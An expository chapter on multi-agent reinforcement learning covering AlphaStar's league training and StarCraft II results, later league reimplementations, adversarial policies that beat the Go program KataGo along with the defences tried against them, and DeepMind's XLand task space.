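While OpenAI was studying hide-and-seek, DeepMind was training agents for StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game with professional players and a far wider range of strategies. Its program, AlphaStar, trained in a league against other learning agents and frozen past versions. In 2019 it reached the top tier of the game's official ranking. Because AlphaStar started by imitating human games, it is a good case for asking how much of a curriculum competition can supply by itself.

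### Why plain self-play fails in StarCraft II

Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, new technology and an army. A player loses when all of their buildings are gone. The three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, have such different units that each needs its own strategies. The game runs in real time, so a player has to run an economy and fight battles at the same time.

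At every step an agent chooses what type of action to take, which units will carry it out, what to target and when to make its next decision. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, estimated that there are about 10²⁶ possible combinations. A game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, and only the result at the end shows whether they were any good. Players also see only the parts of the map that their own units can see, so they have to send scouts to find out what the opponent is building.

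Trial and error rarely finds a new strategy in a game like StarCraft II. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so reinforcement learning pushes it back to ground units. It would discover that aircraft are worth having only if, by chance, it built them and used them well over thousands of steps.

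StarCraft II also has no single best strategy, because most armies have a counter. An agent that trains only against its latest self can therefore cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. It can also forget strategies it has learned. Suppose an agent plays two openings equally well, but one improves faster with practice. The agent will use that opening more and more, and the other will get less practice and soon look worse than it is. DeepMind's researchers found that fictitious self-play, the neural-network form of fictitious play, did not produce strong agents either.

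### The first matches against professionals

DeepMind first tested AlphaStar in private matches. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0, and a week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's ten strongest Protoss players, by the same score. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map, although TLO normally plays Zerg. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019 in the post *AlphaStar* (2019).

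The league behind these agents ran for 14 days. New agents branched off from existing ones, each with its own objective, such as beating a particular rival or winning with more of a certain unit. Early agents favoured risky surprise attacks. Later agents could stop these attacks, and they moved on to slower strategies that built a stronger economy first. At the end, the researchers computed a Nash equilibrium of the league's results and drew the match agents from that mixture. They never drew the same agent twice, so neither professional could use what he had learned about one opponent in the next game.

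Many StarCraft players thought the matches were unfair. AlphaStar read the positions and properties of units directly from the game and could observe every visible part of the map at once, while people have to move a camera. DeepMind pointed out that its agents averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and concluded that the agents had won by making better decisions. Five days later, it clarified that keys that rapidly repeat a command had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

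Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the players' fastest moments. MaNa's action rate peaked early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's peaked in battle. After setting aside empty clicks and orders to the base, Korzekwa found no clear case in 15 games between professionals of anyone exceeding 400 to 450 actions per minute over five seconds of combat. AlphaStar approached or exceeded 500 in each of its five wins against MaNa, and every action was precise. Korzekwa judged that speed had probably decided the matches, but warned that separating useful actions from useless ones was quite subjective.

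On the day of the announcement, MaNa played one more game, live, and beat a new agent that had to move a camera as humans do. The agent had trained for seven days, and its rating on DeepMind's internal leaderboard was above 7,000, almost as high as that of an agent without the camera restriction. Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019) reported that DeepMind had not been able to test the new agent against a professional before the game. The agent massed one type of unit, the Stalker. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, credits MaNa's victory to careful scouting and an army of Immortals, a heavier unit.

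Korzekwa added that MaNa had found a way to harass the agent that it never responded to sensibly. He thought the camera and the short training were more likely causes of the defeat, but he could not rule out that the earlier agents had the same flaw and that nobody had played them long enough to find it. The internal rating could not settle this, because if no agent in the league used MaNa's tactic, a weakness to it would not have lowered any agent's score.

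### New restrictions

DeepMind changed both the playing conditions and the training for the version described in *Nature*. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's second post, published on 30 October, lists the main differences. AlphaStar now used a camera, played as and against all three races, and competed on Battle.net, the game's official online service. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. The new league started only from agents trained to imitate humans, whereas the earlier one had also drawn on agents from past experiments.

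The camera handicapped agents trained only by imitation, which beat the strongest standard computer opponent in 96 per cent of games without it and 87 per cent with it. But in a small-scale test, agents trained with no cap on actions ended up with a lower rating (1,392) than those trained under the cap (1,540). Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training perfecting the control of single units instead of learning different strategies.

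TLO approved the new conditions and said that AlphaStar's control no longer felt superhuman. By then he had joined the project as an adviser, and he is a co-author of the paper, so his assessment was not independent.

### What the agents took from human games

Each agent learned to imitate human players before it entered the league. The researchers collected 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent and trained a network to predict each player's next action. They trained it further on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. The resulting "supervised" agent could build every unit in the game and varied its play from one game to the next.

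Reinforcement learning started from this agent. The reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, all at the end of the game. Human games continued to influence the agents during this stage in two ways:

- Throughout training, an agent paid a penalty when the probabilities it gave to different actions moved away from those of the supervised agent.
- The main agents often had a human strategy to follow. The researchers summed up each recorded game in a statistic, z, which lists the first 20 buildings and units that the player made and everything that was present later on. In training, an agent received a z drawn at random from the recordings and sometimes earned extra reward for sticking to it.

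The second device addresses the problem of the two openings. An agent would normally stop playing an opening that currently loses, but as long as z specifies that opening, the agent has to keep practising it and may eventually learn to play it well.

While an agent trains, part of its network estimates who is winning, and this estimate helps to work out which actions were good. During training only, the researchers also gave this part the opponent's view of the game, which the agent did not have when choosing its actions. In a separate test, agents trained this way won 82 per cent of their games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22 per cent for agents trained without the opponent's view.

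### Three kinds of agent

DeepMind came to think that ordinary self-play, in which every agent tries to win, was not enough. It compared its solution to preparing for a tournament. A training partner who wants to help a friend improve will attack the friend's weak spots, even with tactics that would fail against anyone else. In the league, agents called exploiters do this.

The league had twelve learning agents, four for each race. The three main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could counter. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of an agent, which stayed in the league as a "player" for others to train against. The three types differed in which opponents they played, when the system copied them and whether it reset them afterwards.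 In the table, a step is one decision by an agent.

| Type | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Return to the supervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against all past players; 15% PFSP against past main exploiters and older main agents that it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter (3) | The current main agents, or their older versions if these are too strong | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
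| League exploiter (6) | PFSP against all past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a copy, with a probability of 25% |

PFSP is prioritised fictitious self-play, the weighted variant of fictitious play.

Suppose a main exploiter discovers an early attack that wins 75 per cent of its games against all three main agents. A frozen copy joins the league, and the exploiter is reset to the supervised agent and trains to find another weakness. The main agents play the copy often while they are losing to it, and less often once they have learned to stop the attack. If they later forget the defence, they face the copy again in the 15 per cent of games set aside for opponents they can no longer beat.

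Restarting the exploiters keeps them varied. An exploiter that continued from its last success would probably refine the same attack, but restarting from human play may lead it to a different one. The main agents never restart, since they are supposed to accumulate everything they learn from the exploiters.

A new exploiter starts at a disadvantage, because it plays like a decent human amateur and its opponents may have trained for weeks. So if it wins fewer than 20 per cent of its games against the current main agents, it plays at least half of its games against their older versions.

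DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, a public reimplementation, shows one way to implement the 15 per cent. The program first checks whether the main agent wins less than 30 per cent of its games against any past main exploiter. If so, it draws the opponent from the past main exploiters. If not, it checks whether the agent wins less than 70 per cent against any older version of a main agent and, if so, draws from the older versions. Otherwise, the agent plays another game of self-play.

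The league resembles PSRO, which adds best responses to a growing population, but it doesn't solve a payoff table to decide which agents should play each other, and its twelve agents all learn at the same time. The researchers chose the three roles, the percentages and the 70 per cent threshold, but they didn't have to specify which weaknesses the exploiters should look for.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

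Fictitious self-play spreads its games evenly, so late in training it wastes most of them on opponents that the learner nearly always beats. PFSP gives each opponent a weight instead. If x(B) is the learner's probability of beating opponent B, then the probability of choosing B is

f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C)),

where the sum runs over all candidates C, and f is a function that turns a win rate into a weight. AlphaStar used two such functions:

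f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

f_var(x) = x(1 − x).

The exponent p is a positive number that the researchers set. The larger it is, the more the games concentrate on the hardest opponents.

If a learner beats three past players in 90, 50 and 10 per cent of games, f_hard with p = 2 gives them weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. Each player's share of the games is its weight divided by the total, 1.07. Under f_var the weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, and the total is 0.43.

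| Learner's win rate | Share under fictitious self-play | Share under f_hard, p = 2 | Share under f_var |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The default weighting was f_hard, which pushes an agent to beat everyone in the league. Its advantage is clearest when the league contains one exploiter among many weaker players. If an agent wins 95 per cent of its games against 99 players and 10 per cent against one exploiter, its average is still 94 per cent. Under fictitious self-play, only one game in a hundred would be against the exploiter, and the agent could ignore it with little effect on its average. Under f_hard with p = 2, about 77 per cent of the games are against the exploiter. Vinyals and colleagues describe fictitious self-play as maximising the average result and f_hard as approximately maximising the worst one.

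But a learner that loses every game gets as little guidance from the results as one that wins every game. The weight under f_var is highest at a win rate of one half and falls to zero at both ends, so it favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. The main exploiters used it while they were catching up, and so did main agents that were struggling. Suppose a fresh exploiter beats three old versions of a main agent in 50, 20 and 2 per cent of games, the last being the most recent. Their shares are 58, 37 and 5 per cent. As the exploiter improves, its win rate against the oldest version rises above one half and its games shift towards the newer ones. (The expression x(1 − x) reappears in later research on choosing training environments, as a measure of how much an agent can still learn from a task.)

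### What each part of the league contributed

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers ran ablations, experiments that leave out one component at a time. These were much smaller than the main run, with a single map, only Protoss against Protoss, and 10 billion steps of training. Except in tests of the league itself, the researchers used only main agents, which split their games evenly between self-play and PFSP. Each agent received an Elo rating from 11,000 games against a fixed set of test opponents. On this scale, a program that does nothing scores 0, the game's easiest computer opponent scores 418, and its "elite" opponent scores 603.

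Vinyals and colleagues first compared ways of choosing opponents. Besides the rating, they measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| PFSP and self-play, half each | 1,540 | 71% |

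The mixture's rating was only 21 points higher than that of self-play alone. But on average, self-play alone produced an agent that lost more often than it won against at least one of its own past versions. Agents that trained only against old opponents remembered what they had learned but improved slowly. The mixture improved as fast as self-play without the forgetting, so the full league used both methods.

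The main agents' rating was 1,540 in a league of main agents only. It rose to 1,693 when the researchers added main exploiters, and to 1,824 when they also added league exploiters.

DeepMind's researchers also compared whole leagues using relative population performance, a measure from Balduzzi and colleagues. It treats each league as one player in a game. Each player picks a mixture of its agents, knowing how every agent does against every agent in the other league, and the score is the result when neither player can improve its mixture. A league with a weakness does badly because the other player will pick agents that exploit it. The league of main agents alone scored 6 per cent, the one with main exploiters 35 per cent and the full league 62 per cent.

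The exploiters made a large difference, and by this measure a larger one than the ratings suggest. But each exploiter is an extra learner that plays its own games, and the comparison did not include a league with the same number of extra main agents instead. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from having more agents and more experience.

The main run gives further evidence that the exploiters worked as DeepMind intended. The researchers counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the players, in which each player beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that included an exploiter and about 200 among main agents only. Part of this gap arose because nine of the twelve learners were exploiters. But if every learner had contributed equally many players, groups of three with an exploiter would outnumber groups without one by only 63 to 1, whereas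 the actual ratio of cycles was about 15,000 to 1. The exploiters kept forming cycles, while newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

Main exploiters also became less successful as training went on, presumably because the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to find. As another check, the researchers trained 17 agents to follow particular human strategies, such as an early attack with cannons, and kept them out of the league. The main agents beat a growing share of them. But these test agents had learned from the same human recordings, so the check could not measure how AlphaStar would handle a strategy absent from both the recordings and the league.

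### The weight of the human data

Another ablation removed the human games and put them back bit by bit.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point for reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategies to follow (z) | 1,540 |

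Agents that learned only by playing one another did a little better than a program that does nothing, and far worse than the easiest computer opponent. Agents trained only by imitation scored almost 800 points higher than those trained only by playing one another.

In the third row, agents started from human play and were then free to change it, and competition added only 84 points to what they had learned by imitation. It added much more when they were kept close to human strategies. The recordings supplied a range of sensible ways to play, and competition improved them and showed which ones worked. This agrees with the 2019 manifesto's claim that learning is better at refining a behaviour than at finding one. But it goes against the hope that competition would also lead agents to find new behaviours, as it had in hide-and-seek, where they began with random movements in a far simpler world.

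The runs behind the 149 had no exploiters and were less than a tenth as long as the main run, so they do not prove that agents could never learn StarCraft II from scratch. DeepMind nevertheless wrote in its October post that, without prior knowledge, even a strong league would have almost no chance of developing successful strategies in such a complex game.

AlphaStar had something like the manifesto's cultural memory, but it came from people. Human players had developed the openings in the recordings over years of competition, and the league started from there. Once it was running, the league came close to a true autocurriculum because the agents challenged one another, but they searched for answers within a range set by human strategies.

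### The test on Battle.net

The full league trained for 44 days. Each of the twelve agents used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips and played 16,000 games at a time. By the end, the league contained almost 900 frozen players.

From July 2019, DeepMind tested AlphaStar against the public on the European servers. *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, published by the game's maker, Blizzard, explained that players could opt in, after which the normal matchmaking system might pair them with AlphaStar. The accounts were anonymous, so players did not know when they were facing a program. The researchers tested three versions for each race, using only the main agents, which were now free to choose their own strategies.

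| Version | League training | Games per race | Place among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | None | 30 | Top 16% |
| Mid | 27 days | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days | 30 more | Top 0.15% on average |

The final version reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three were at Grandmaster level, the tier reserved for the best 200 players in a region. It won 61 of its last 90 games, with 25 wins out of 30 as Protoss and 18 out of 30 as each of the other races. TLO's rating was 6,336, slightly above AlphaStar's best. In Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close" to a world champion.

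Anonymity was hard to keep. After 50 games with the middle version, some players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and that recordings showed actions that would be very difficult for a person. The researchers stopped that test and spread the final games over several accounts.

According to Packt Hub, Blizzard said AlphaStar played anonymously because DeepMind wanted to see it play against people's "usual mix of strategies". This is a fair way to measure ordinary strength, but it meant that hardly anyone could study AlphaStar and prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly. In Capture the Flag, repeated play had let two professional testers beat DeepMind's agents consistently on one map.

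Some evidence suggested that determined opponents might have succeeded here too. Before the paper came out, Korzekwa watched recordings shared by players who believed they had faced AlphaStar. Their opponents sometimes walled themselves into their own bases, crowded their armies into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single enemy, or stuck to a strategy that was plainly failing. He thought the mistakes resembled the one MaNa had exploited in January. Churchill believed AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen, and MaNa said in October that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

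## Weaknesses that self-play and leagues leave behind, 2019–2026

AlphaStar's Grandmaster rating measured its average strength against the people it played. They may not have included the opponent best able to beat it, which determines its exploitability. A league is supposed to produce such opponents during training. After 2019, some researchers outside DeepMind tested this by rebuilding the StarCraft league, while others attacked Go programs that had trained by self-play.

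### Rebuilding the StarCraft league

In *TStarBot-X* (2020), Han, Xiong and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tried to follow AlphaStar's method on a smaller budget. Their league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing only Zerg against Zerg on a single map. The main agent kept improving, but within five days of training the league had settled on a narrow range of strategies. Han and colleagues attributed this to too little exploration and the nature of Zerg-against-Zerg games.

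They then added variety by hand. They picked six sets of human recordings, each featuring particular units or strategies, and trained a separate starting agent on each. One new kind of exploiter started from one of these six agents instead of the general one. Two other new kinds continued training from old agents that still had exploitable weaknesses. The revised league produced a wider range of units and strategies. After 26 and 33 days, its main agent beat two players from the game's master tier 5–0 and 4–1, though neither player specialised in Zerg and the agent did not have to use a camera.

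TStarBot-X played 6,300 games at a time, while AlphaStar played 192,000, so DeepMind's league may not have stalled in the same way. But in both projects, much of the variety came from recordings of human games.

A second Tencent team found that exploiters can stop finding weaknesses that the main agent still has. For *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) built their own version of AlphaStar, and its exploiters won less and less against the main agent. After ten days of training, that main agent won 70.2 per cent of its games on average against a large pool of agents, but only 1 per cent against the hardest opponent in the pool. DeepMind had seen a similar decline in its own exploiters' results, which could also mean that the main agent had few weaknesses left.

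Huang and colleagues also watched the recordings from DeepMind's Battle.net test. They saw Grandmaster players beat the original AlphaStar easily with uncommon strategies, such as an early attack with cannons, and noted that AlphaStar rarely scouted.

Their own system, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a specific plan to follow. The plans come from a list of 193 strategies taken from human games. For each one, the system records how often the main agent wins with it and how closely the main agent manages to follow it. It then creates two new kinds of exploiter:

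- An exploitative exploiter starts as a copy of the current main agent and practises one of the plans with which the main agent wins most. It keeps the same plan until its next reset, so it can look for weaknesses in the main agent's detailed control of units.
- An explorative exploiter starts from the agent trained on human games and receives one of the plans that the main agent follows worst. It looks for weaknesses to unfamiliar strategies.

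AlphaStar's reward for resembling a human plan did not work well for unfamiliar plans. Agents earned it by building a plan's common units and leaving out the crucial ones. ROA-Star rewards its explorative exploiters for each item they build in the right order, up to the first mistake. An extra training signal pushes them towards the item they should have built.

ROA-Star also uses a separate network, trained on human games, to estimate the opponent's hidden buildings and units from the visible ones. Agents earn a reward when this estimate improves over the next 30 seconds, which encourages them to scout. In a five-day test against one strategy built around Stalkers, this method raised the main agent's win rate from 22 to 52 per cent.

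With both changes, the main agent's average win rate against the same pool was 84.1 per cent, and its worst was 44 per cent. The average rose by 14 percentage points and the worst case by 43, from 1 per cent, so most of the benefit would hardly show in an ordinary rating. The 1 per cent figure comes from a small copy of AlphaStar that trained for ten days, and DeepMind's own agents may have had a better worst case.

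Huang and colleagues then gave the final ROA-Star agent a test that AlphaStar never had. Three professionals each played it 20 times, in two sessions a week apart. They could study recordings between games, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star finished 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. It led every player at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently. However, ROA-Star must have lost most of the later games in the two matches that ended level, and 20 games per player are too few to tell where the decline would have stopped.

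### The attack on KataGo

ROA-Star was roughly as good as its human opponents, so some of its losses may simply reflect its skill level. KataGo, a free Go program that learns by AlphaZero-style self-play, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it.

Their adversary started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could get that network's output for any position but had no access to its weights. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, it first played early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more positions before each move.

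The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. It took one corner and scattered a few stones elsewhere. KataGo, far ahead by normal standards, passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules KataGo used, the stones stayed and KataGo got no points for the territory around them. The researchers blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

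A second adversary, trained against the protected program, found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at 99 per cent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

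This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo already plays well above the best human level. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

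The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. KataGo beats those amateurs, so a rock-paper-scissors cycle reappears at a superhuman level. Wojciech Czarnecki had compared games to a spinning top, suggesting that such cycles would shrink as players improved.

People can carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Others have repeated the attack by hand against KataGo and four other strong programs: ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

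### How self-play missed the ring

In self-play, both sides share any misjudgement. Suppose Black has a ring that the network wrongly rates as safe. White uses the same network, so it plays elsewhere instead of attacking the ring. The ring survives, which seems to confirm the estimate. Large rings are also rare in ordinary games, so the network gets little training on them.

Adding past versions of KataGo to its pool of training opponents would probably not have helped much. Wang and colleagues found that the attack also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, so many earlier versions had the same weakness. The winning opponent also loses to amateurs, so a search for strong players would discard it. AlphaStar's league allows exploiters to be weak overall, which is an argument for leagues, but none of these studies tested a full league in Go.

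KataGo's developer had encountered a milder version of this weakness before. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, describes a famous Go problem that modern programs all got wrong despite hundreds of thousands of ordinary games against themselves. The developer trained KataGo on that one problem for a week.

### Three defences

After the ring attack became public, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the updated KataGo.

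*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested newer versions of this defence and two other defences. In the table, search is the number of positions the defender examines per move.

| Defending program | Adversary | Defender's search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
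| The same | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

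In the gift attack, which did not involve a ring, KataGo let the adversary capture two stones where KataGo could normally recapture one immediately. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the recapture, and the adversary rescued a group that had seemed dead. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received an input marking forbidden moves. The attack took only 6 per cent as much compute as KataGo's training, but it became less effective when KataGo searched more.

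For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary against the current KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. In each defensive phase, 18 per cent of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. After nine rounds, KataGo still beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but it lost to the adversary from the last round and to a new one that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions. All these adversaries used some form of ring.

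The defence made attacks harder. The new adversary used less than 5 per cent of the defender's total compute. It won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched modestly, but only 4 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. The original attack had quickly carried over to deeper searches, whereas the new one stopped improving.

The third defence changed the network's architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached about top human level and won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained ring attack beat it in 78 per cent of games.

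Self-play was named as a likely remaining cause once convolution had been ruled out as the sole one. But a network can have the weakness without ever playing itself, as Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and had each play the original adversary from positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70 per cent of its games to the attack, and a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost 24 per cent. The cause may be that rings are rare in the training games, whoever plays them. The mixed network's advantage is provisional, because Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it.

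KataGo's public training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026. According to its site, the new models are stronger, but their ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which may inflate them slightly. Like AlphaStar's internal rating, these ratings cannot reveal a weakness that no opponent in the pool exploits.

### More opponents, or too many strategies

According to a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo might have one or two bugs that training against adversaries could remove, or there might always be another exploit, however many its developer fixed.

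The optimistic interpretation is that the defenders have not trained against enough adversaries. KataGo learned to stop every fixed attack with fairly little compute, and it retained its defences. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more of this training would make successful attacks too compute-intensive to find. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defender, so finding attacks with less compute would allow many more rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate method, MADRID, which searches without training an adversary for a varied set of situations in which an agent fails.

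Results from a smaller game also support this reading. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) studied Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. The researchers trained new opponents to exploit frozen versions of Solly. These opponents won about one point per round against a version from early in training, and less against later versions.

On a pessimistic reading, no pool of opponents that a system generates for itself can cover enough of the game. The rings in Go vary in size, position, the group they enclose and the stones around them. If each of these four features came in ten forms, there would be 10,000 combinations, and an adversary needs only one that works. Tseng and colleagues report that people find the differences between the rings slight and can defend against all of them about equally well. KataGo's defences did not carry over smoothly from one ring to the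 next, so it may have to train against a great many of them. The gift attack showed that there are other kinds of weakness too.

Larger opponent pools have helped elsewhere but haven't solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training methods in a two-player game and found that policies from a league or from PSRO were generally harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. An exploiter that trained for long enough still beat all of them more than half the time. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker program designed to exploit weak players, trains against a league, a fixed set of hand-made flawed opponents and its own past versions. The past versions add styles of play that the hand-made set lacks.

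The Go results so far fit the pessimistic reading better, though nine rounds are a small sample. It would be more informative to measure the compute needed to find a successful new attack after ten, a hundred and a thousand rounds, with the defender's search held constant. If that amount rose much faster than the compute needed for defence, more training would eventually make attacks impractical. If it levelled off, adding opponents of the same kind would not be enough. Researchers could also train KataGo on some kinds of ring and test it on kinds left out of training, to see whether it learns the general idea or only the examples.

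Both Go teams suggest PSRO as a possible improvement on self-play, and Wang and colleagues also suggest AlphaStar's league. A fair test would give each method the same amount of compute, then attack the resulting programs with new adversaries on equal budgets. Each adversary would need to be trained several times from different starting points, because a single attempt can get stuck. This apparently happened in the nine-round experiment, where three intermediate versions of KataGo looked fairly robust against the adversaries trained to beat them until the last round's adversary beat all three.

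## XLand and training across generated games, 2021

AlphaStar and KataGo faced a stream of new opponents, but each kept playing the same game. In 2021 DeepMind began to vary the games as well. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D environment DeepMind built in which a program generates both the landscape and the players' goals. DeepMind trained agents on millions of the resulting tasks. This was a new answer to the manifesto's problem problem, because the variety no longer had to come entirely from opponents.

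### A space of tasks

An XLand task consists of a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the co-players, who may be rivals or partners. For n players, a task x is

x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ)),

where w is the world, gᵢ is the goal of player i and πᵢ is that player's policy. Player 1 is the agent in training, so its own policy is not part of the task.

Changing any one part of a task can change what the agent has to do. Suppose its goal is to hold a purple or a yellow sphere. In an open room, it can walk to the nearer one. If walls block the view, it has to remember the way. If a co-player tags it on sight, it may do better to hide or to tag first.

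The world is the layout at the start of a game. A program builds it by fitting together floor tiles and ramps and scattering cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple and yellow. A game has up to three players, each carrying one of two gadgets. One gadget freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to where it started. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time. The agent receives a first-person image, its own goal and a signal showing whether it is holding something. It does not see the other players' goals or its own reward.

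Goals consist of predicates, simple statements that are true or false at any moment. A predicate says that one thing is near, on, seeing or holding another, or that it is not. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal, such as "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". At every step the player earns 1 if all the predicates of at least one option are true, and 0 otherwise:

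r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s),

where φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if predicate j of option i is true in state s, and 0 if it is false.

Two-player hide-and-seek needs only one predicate for each player:

- Seeker: see(me, opponent)
- Hider: not(see(opponent, me))

"Me" refers to the player with the goal, so exactly one of the two players scores at every step. If the seeker can see the hider for 300 of the 900 steps, the seeker ends with 300 points and the hider with 600.

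Adding "or hold a yellow sphere" to the seeker's goal in hide-and-seek makes the game less competitive. The game's two predicates now have four combinations of true and false. In one of them, the hider is out of sight and the seeker has the sphere, so both players score. Stooke and colleagues define a game's competitiveness as the share of combinations in which only some players score, out of all those in which anyone does. Hide-and-seek has a competitiveness of 1, and the altered version has 3/4. A series of small edits like this can turn a fully competitive game into a fully cooperative one.

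Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 predicates, arranged in three options of three predicates each, allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games. A square of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ landscapes. These figures count combinations, so many of the games differ only in the colour of a sphere.

### Learning on the current tasks

Training runs in three nested loops that operate over seconds, hours and days. In the innermost loop, each agent learns by reinforcement on the tasks it currently receives.

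DeepMind's goal-attentive agent, or GOAT, has a network with a part designed for goals that contain "or". Such a goal is worth at least as much as its best option, since the agent can always ignore the others. The network keeps a memory of what the agent has seen and uses the goal to pick out the relevant parts. It does this once for the whole goal and once for each option, and estimates how much reward each would bring by the end of the game. When the estimate for an option is higher than the current estimate for the whole goal, the network switches to that option.

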